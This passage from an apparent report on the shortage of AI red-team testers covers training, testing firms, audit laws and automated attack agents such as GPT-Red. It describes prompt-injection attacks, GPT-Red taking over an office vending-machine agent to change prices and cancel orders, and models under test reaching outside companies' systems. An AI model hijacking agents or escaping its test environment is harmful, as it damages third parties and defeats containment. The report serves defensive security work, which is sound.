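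Individuals are more enthusiastic. ISC2 found that 17% had an AI-focused qualification and 53% planned to get one, but these may have little to do with testing AI systems. ISC2 ran the survey in July and August 2025, so none of the 17% can have held the OffSec or GIAC certificate for AI testers, and few, if any, can have held AAISM. When respondents described how they were developing their AI skills, 48% were gaining general knowledge, 35% were studying the risks of AI products to understand vulnerabilities and exploits, and 22% were learning to audit the security of AI systems.

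Help Net Security's *AI can’t fix cybersecurity’s hiring problem* reports that 38% of organisations in SANS's workforce survey said they provide comprehensive AI security training. Respondents judged for themselves what counted as "comprehensive", so a company could reasonably choose that answer if it had taught all its staff not to paste customer records into a chatbot, even if nobody there had learned to attack one.

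The need for training seems to be growing. In SANS's separate survey on AI, 73% of practitioners said AI had changed their team's training requirements, up from 51% in 2025. SANS Institute (2026) links the rise to overseeing AI tools and integrating them into existing jobs, so training budgets that grow for this reason may not fund any red teaming.

### Whether training closes the gap

No published study appears to measure how well people test AI systems at work before and after one of these courses. Providers describe their labs, exams and content in detail, but these descriptions don't show how many additional serious flaws a graduate finds. The best substitute is a practical exam, which shows that someone could attack a realistic system on one day, though a candidate who passes may have been able to do so before the course.

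A training company could run a useful study fairly cheaply by building a small AI product with ten known flaws and asking people who had signed up for a course to test it, half before the course and half after. Suppose those who had finished the course found six flaws on average and the others four, with a typical spread of two flaws within each group. That difference would be just large enough to be unlikely to be chance with ten people per group, but not with five. The study would also need to count false reports, since a course might only teach people to flag everything. A second test six months later, on a different product, would show whether the skill lasted.

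Even if a course works, the employer benefits only while the person stays. Among ISC2's respondents, 23% blamed skills shortages partly on difficulty keeping people with in-demand skills. Learn Prompting advertises its *AI Red Teaming & AI Security Masterclass* by saying that median pay for AI red teamers and AI security specialists is near $178,000, citing only "industry data". The figure is part of a sales pitch, but a ten-person company has reason to worry that its newly trained developer will get a better offer. Training two people for a few days each may be safer than putting one through an expensive course.

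The material also dates quickly. In May 2026, SEC536 was a trial version with two days and ten labs. By late November it had grown by half. If SANS kept all the old labs, someone who took the early version would have missed a third of the current ones. Learn Prompting's certificate expires after a year, while AAISM needs renewing every three years, according to *Certification* on O*NET OnLine, a US government database of occupations. The difference makes some sense, because the principles of deciding who may approve an agent's actions change more slowly than the prompts that get round a model's refusals.

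Attack courses also teach material that changes slowly. A tester who understands why models confuse instructions with data can write new attacks after developers block this year's jailbreaks. Methods for mapping a system or checking permissions should stay useful even longer. These parts are a better basis for comparing courses than the number of jailbreaks on the syllabus.

### Gaining experience without a team

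People with no red team to join can now get plenty of practice. Executive Offense, a security newsletter, lists 71 free labs for attacking AI systems, up from 23 when the list began, as well as seven competitions and five bug bounties. The bounties are closest to real work, because the target is a live product and the finder has to convince its owner that the flaw matters. They also have rules about what is allowed, so learners get some experience of working within limits.

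Mentors are harder to find. A bug bounty programme may reject a report with a one-line explanation, and most practice labs only confirm that an attack worked. Learners won't find out from either that they spent two days on a minor flaw and missed a serious one next to it. They can partly make up for this by writing up each exercise as a report, with the steps, success rate, likely cause and a proposed fix, and asking a working tester to criticise it.

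A small employer can provide some of the missing experience itself. Its developer knows the product and has permission to attack a test copy, which no lab can offer. If the company hires an outside tester, it can ask for the developer to join the scoping, run some of the attacks and draft part of the report. The engagement may take a little longer, but the developer will have worked through a whole test of the system he has to protect.

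## Outside testers and AI agents in place of staff

A company that can't hire or train a tester can pay an outsider to attack its product or have an AI agent do it. Employers already do both for security work in general. ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025), the report on its 2025 workforce study, found that 20% of organisations make up for missing skills by outsourcing work, 19% by bringing in third-party service providers and 17% by hiring temporary contractors. A quarter use AI and automation.

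Respondents could choose more than one of the three kinds of outside help, so the share using at least one could be anywhere from 20% to 56%. ISC2 asked about all security skills, and much of the outside work may be watching for network alerts. The figures suggest that many employers are used to buying security skills, but they are not evidence that these employers have bought a test of an AI system.

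### Choosing a testing firm

A client that hires a testing firm still has to provide a test copy of the product, explain what would hurt the business most, and fix what the testers find.

Testing firms usually quote for each job, so a small buyer has to guess the cost at first. At an assumed $1,500 per tester per day, two testers for a five-day week would cost $15,000. The veterinary software company would pay $1,500 for one tester to spend two half-days helping with the goals and the flags.

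OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling* is a free guide for buyers. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* covers its advice, and the table lists that advice as questions.

| Question for the firm | Good answer | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| What will you attack? | Tool calls, stored memory and actions, over several turns and sessions | Only the text of the model's replies |
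| Where do your attacks come from? | Custom tests that produce new findings | A stock jailbreak library presented as original work |
| How much will you cover? | Named risks, with a measured rate for each | "One-click" testing or complete coverage |
| How do you rate severity? | A method the client can follow, with a person checking serious findings | A score that nobody can explain or reproduce |
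| What happens to our data? | Specific rules on storage, access and outside model providers | No specific answer |

OWASP separates simple systems, such as chatbots and assistants that search company documents, from advanced ones that call tools or work with other agents. A firm that runs a question-and-answer chatbot has no reason to pay for multi-agent tests. The veterinary assistant can move appointments, so it counts as advanced even though the company is tiny.

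A buyer with no expertise may struggle to tell a new finding from a generic one. The buyer can test the testers fairly easily by secretly planting two or three flaws in the test copy, such as a client record that every clinic can read. If the testers miss all of them, the buyer should be wary of a clean report. Finding them all doesn't prove much, because developers tend to plant flaws they already understand.

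### Bug bounties and public institutes

In a bug bounty, a company pays outside testers for the flaws they find instead of for their time. The company publishes what testers may and may not attack, promises not to take legal action against anyone who follows the rules, and sets rewards by severity. A tester who finds a flaw sends in the steps to reproduce it. The company, or a platform acting for it, checks that the steps work and pays the first person to report the flaw.

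The company should probably pay once for each route into an AI product, however many wordings of the attack someone submits. It should also ask for the attack's success rate, because a checker who stops after ten failed attempts could reject a real flaw and annoy the person who found it.

A bounty costs little in rewards if nobody finds anything, but someone has to read every report. If 100 arrive in the first month and each takes 45 minutes, reading them will take 75 hours, almost half of one developer's working month. A small company could limit the number of reports by inviting only a few testers, but it still couldn't be sure that any of them would test the most important feature, because bounty hunters choose where to look. A hired tester can at least agree to examine that feature.

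Public institutes are less useful as substitutes for staff. The UK AI Security Institute concentrates on the most advanced models, so it is unlikely to test a small firm's product, such as a booking assistant for vets. The firm can still use the institute's free Inspect framework and read its published research.

### Audit laws and the same small pool

Testing firms will soon have more work from large AI developers. In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, which requires those developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. California and New York impose similar transparency duties but don't require this audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). A developer that doesn't have the audit done faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation.

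The audit requirement in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Few companies meet both conditions. The auditor checks whether the developer has published and followed a plan for managing catastrophic risks and assesses the developer's internal controls, rather than carrying out a red-team exercise.

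The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, the Act's term for the most advanced models. An accountancy firm could qualify by bringing in specialists, who may be the same people who would otherwise test products. The developer's plan must also describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. This assessment is closer to red teaming than the audit is, though the Act doesn't set a minimum amount of outside testing.

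If ten developers each needed four specialists for three months a year, the audits would require the equivalent of ten full-time specialists. That is very few for the security profession as a whole, but it could matter in a speciality where only a little over 90 people have worked on HackerOne's AI red-teaming engagements.

The rules on independence could make the shortage worse. A developer can't hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The Act lets the developer pay for the audit but doesn't define "financial interest". It therefore isn't clear whether a firm that earns much of its income from red teaming for a developer could also audit that developer. If not, each developer would need one group of specialists for testing and another for auditing.

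A California law creates a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering and paying an annual fee. The 2025 version of the bill defined a covered audit as one that a state statute requires an independent auditor to carry out, according to the California State Assembly. If the final definition is similar, a company that voluntarily has its chatbot tested could still hire an unregistered auditor.

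An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one while they are taking part in the audit. This change makes it easier for people to move between jobs in a small field, but an auditor who hopes to work for the company soon after the audit has a reason to be lenient.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, also signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent assessments of AI safety risks. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls it the first of its kind in the US, though McNerney wrote the bill, so his office is not neutral about its importance. All these laws mainly target the risks of large developers' AI models and systems, so a small company may notice only higher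 quotes and longer waits for outside testing. In the longer run, steady demand could persuade more people to enter the field.

### What an agent can take over

AI agents could ease the shortage by doing some of the testing themselves. SANS Institute found that 61% of the 536 practitioners in its 2026 AI survey use AI in red-team work, up from 33% in 2025. Those figures cover all red teaming, including attacks on ordinary networks and software, and SANS gives no separate figure for attacks on AI systems. "Using AI" could mean anything from having an agent run a whole attack to asking a chatbot for help with a script.

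Only 27% of the practitioners described their AI deployments, across all uses, as mature. The survey's 14 sponsors include Microsoft, Google and XBOW, which sells automated penetration testing. They benefit if using AI looks like normal practice, though that alone wouldn't explain a near-doubling in one year.

Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, describe an agent built to attack AI systems. They work at Dreadnode, which makes the agent. The user types a goal in ordinary language, and the agent chooses the attacks, runs them, scores the replies and writes up the findings. It has more than 45 attacks, 450 ways to transform a prompt and 130 scorers to choose from. Pairing each attack with one transformation gives over 20,000 combinations, so a person with a toolkit might spend more time setting up tests than running them.

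In Dreadnode's case study, the agent attacked Llama Scout, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2025. About 85% of its attacks succeeded, without anyone writing code. Dheekonda and colleagues say such agents reduce weeks of work to hours, and Microsoft says much the same of its own tools. But the target was a model, now an old one, rather than a product with customer records and permissions. Most of the goals were ones anyone could name, such as getting the model to help with ransomware. The agent accepts goals in plain English, but that doesn't help a developer who can't tell which goals matter.

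*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) compares the instructions given to human testers and to agents in earlier exercises. People usually worked through simple interfaces but could use their judgement to turn background information into a plan of attack. Agents could work with any interface and target, but they needed detailed instructions on the methods of attack. Someone must first connect the agent to the product, though, which for RAMPART means writing an adapter.

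People usually score their results after the test, while an agent gets a score after each attempt and uses it to decide what to do next. A scoring error can therefore change the course of the agent's test as well as the final count. For example, an agent might make up to 20 attempts at a goal and stop at the first apparent success. If no attack works and the scorer wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies, the agent has a 64% chance of stopping on a false success. Someone who reads the flag later will dismiss it, but the agent will already have skipped its remaining attempts. To avoid this, a company can have the agent continue after a flag, or have a second scorer confirm the flag before the agent stops.

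### OpenAI's test against human red teamers

OpenAI provides the most direct comparison on AI targets. It trained a model, GPT-Red, to attack its other models. During this self-play training, GPT-Red earns rewards for successful attacks, the defending models earn rewards for resisting them, and both improve.

OpenAI recreated the test environments from a public contest in indirect prompt injection, which *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes. The contest included coding agents and agents that operate a computer, and attackers had to conceal what they were doing. Human testers and GPT-Red separately devised attacks on GPT-5.1 in the recreated environments. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human testers in 13%. None of the scenarios or goals had been part of GPT-Red's training.

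A success rate per scenario depends heavily on the number of attempts. Suppose every attempt by either side had a 1% chance of working. A tester who made 14 attempts at each scenario would succeed in about 13% of them, and one who made 183 attempts would succeed in about 84%. Two equally skilled sides could therefore show the same gap if one made 13 times as many attempts, assuming the attempts were independent and the scenarios equally hard. OpenAI would need to give both sides the same number of attempts to compare their skill, and the same budget to compare their value for money.

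The cause of the gap may not matter much to a buyer. If an agent can make 13 times as many attempts for the same money, it will find more flaws even if each attempt is no better than a person's. But someone had already chosen the environments and goals before the test began. Dylan Hunn, one of GPT-Red's creators, told MIT Technology Review that compared with a human red teamer it is "very, very good at finding exactly what will work", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The comparison supports that claim reasonably well, though it is a narrower claim than saying GPT-Red can plan a test.

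GPT-Red has also attacked an agent that resembles a small company's product. The Decoder reports that GPT-Red took control of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, changed the prices and cancelled other customers' orders. Someone who did the same to the veterinary assistant could cancel a clinic's appointments. This is a single case at OpenAI, which built GPT-Red, but it shows that GPT-Red can make an agent take actions as well as give bad answers.

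OpenAI uses GPT-Red's attacks to train its models, which may be how most small firms benefit from it. One class of attack that worked more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 works less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6, according to SiliconANGLE. The Decoder reports that about 3.8% of a stronger set of injections still succeed. If each attempt had an independent 3.8% chance, an attacker would have about even odds of at least one success in 18 attempts. A company that rents the model still has to limit what a successful injection can do.

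### Who can use the most capable models

An agent can test a system only if its underlying model is able to attack it and does not refuse to. In September 2026, OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI plans to widen access through a programme called Daybreak. In April, Anthropic announced a related scheme, Project Glasswing, whose stated aim is to secure critical software.

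Developers restrict these features because attackers can use the same skills. A ten-person booking company would probably be far back in either queue, because it has little critical software to protect and checking its identity and intentions would take about as much effort as checking a large bank's. Hiring a testing firm that already has access may be more practical, if the developer's terms let the firm use the model for clients. Restricted access therefore gives specialist firms another advantage over companies that want to do their own testing.

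Whether a public AI model will help depends on the test. It will probably help a tester ask a booking assistant for another clinic's records in 80 different ways, which takes no advanced cyber skill. It is more likely to refuse to look for a flaw in the server behind the assistant, or to combine several weaknesses to steal data.

The attacking model's refusals can also make a product look safer than the test has shown. If the model refuses to write 40% of 300 planned attacks and the tool records those as failed attacks, only 180 were actually tried. If none of the 180 succeeds, the plausible upper limit on the attack's success rate is about 1.7%, not the 1% that 300 attempts would give. Counting the agent's refusals separately from the product's avoids this error.

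The restrictions may not stay effective for long. *SoK* (2026), a review of how well language models find and fix software flaws, concludes that restricted capabilities reached open-weight models within months. Small firms can then run those models on their own machines without asking permission or sending test data to a supplier, but criminals can run them too. A delay of a few months still helps defenders if those with early access use that time to fix widely used software.

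The same review concludes that by October 2025, agents could find, confirm and patch real software vulnerabilities without human help. This conclusion covers ordinary flaws, such as the outdated video component Microsoft's testers found, but not prompt injection. The number of CVE records more than doubled in 2026, and severe flaws that had gone unnoticed for a decade or more were found several times as often. Much of that rise may be due to better searching rather than worse software. Either way, a small company now has more patches to install, and using an agent to find more flaws won't help if nobody has time to fix them.

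### When a test reaches someone else's systems

Testing capable agents can also put outsiders at risk. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that AI models under test had reached the systems of outside companies. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by its testing partner Irregular, which specialises in the security of advanced models. Google's case also occurred during a test by Irregular.

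This doesn't show that Irregular is careless. A firm that runs a large share of such tests will be involved in a large share of the accidents, even if it is as careful as its competitors. To judge Irregular's record, a client would need to know how many tests it had run without trouble and whether other firms' tests were as demanding. Meta also had an interest in blaming a contractor.

The cases show that large developers can depend on the same supplier. Meta and Google both used Irregular, though they have far more security staff than almost any other company. If a contractor reuses a faulty test environment, the fault can affect several clients at once. Two developers that each think they have an independent check may also miss the same problems. More testing firms would reduce this dependence, but new firms would have to recruit from the same small group of specialists, at least at first.

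Keeping an agent inside a test takes different skills from attacking a chatbot. A human tester who notices an unfamiliar company's name on the screen can stop and ask, but an agent may carry on towards its goal, at any hour and much faster than a person can read the logs. The test environment has to contain the agent even if it ignores its instructions, and building that environment is mostly the work of network and system administrators. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* found that agents in these exercises are commonly told to disregard constraints. This may help an agent attack the target, but it makes safety depend even more on the environment.

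The precautions for a small company are fairly ordinary. The veterinary firm could put its test copy on a network that can connect only to the model it rents, and replace the mail and payment services with dummies. It should give the agent passwords that work nowhere else and keep the logs where the agent can't change them. Before the run, an administrator should confirm that the test machine can't reach an outside address by trying to connect to one. OWASP's criteria also call for a safe sandbox when a test involves destructive actions, so a buyer can reasonably ask a testing firm to demonstrate its sandbox.

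The contract should specify who builds the environment, who watches the agent, who can stop it, and who must notify an outside company if the agent reaches that company's systems. Illinois's new law usually won't settle the last question. It requires AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, but the definition mainly covers death, injury, catastrophic damage and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A test that exposed an outside company's customer records would usually not meet that definition.
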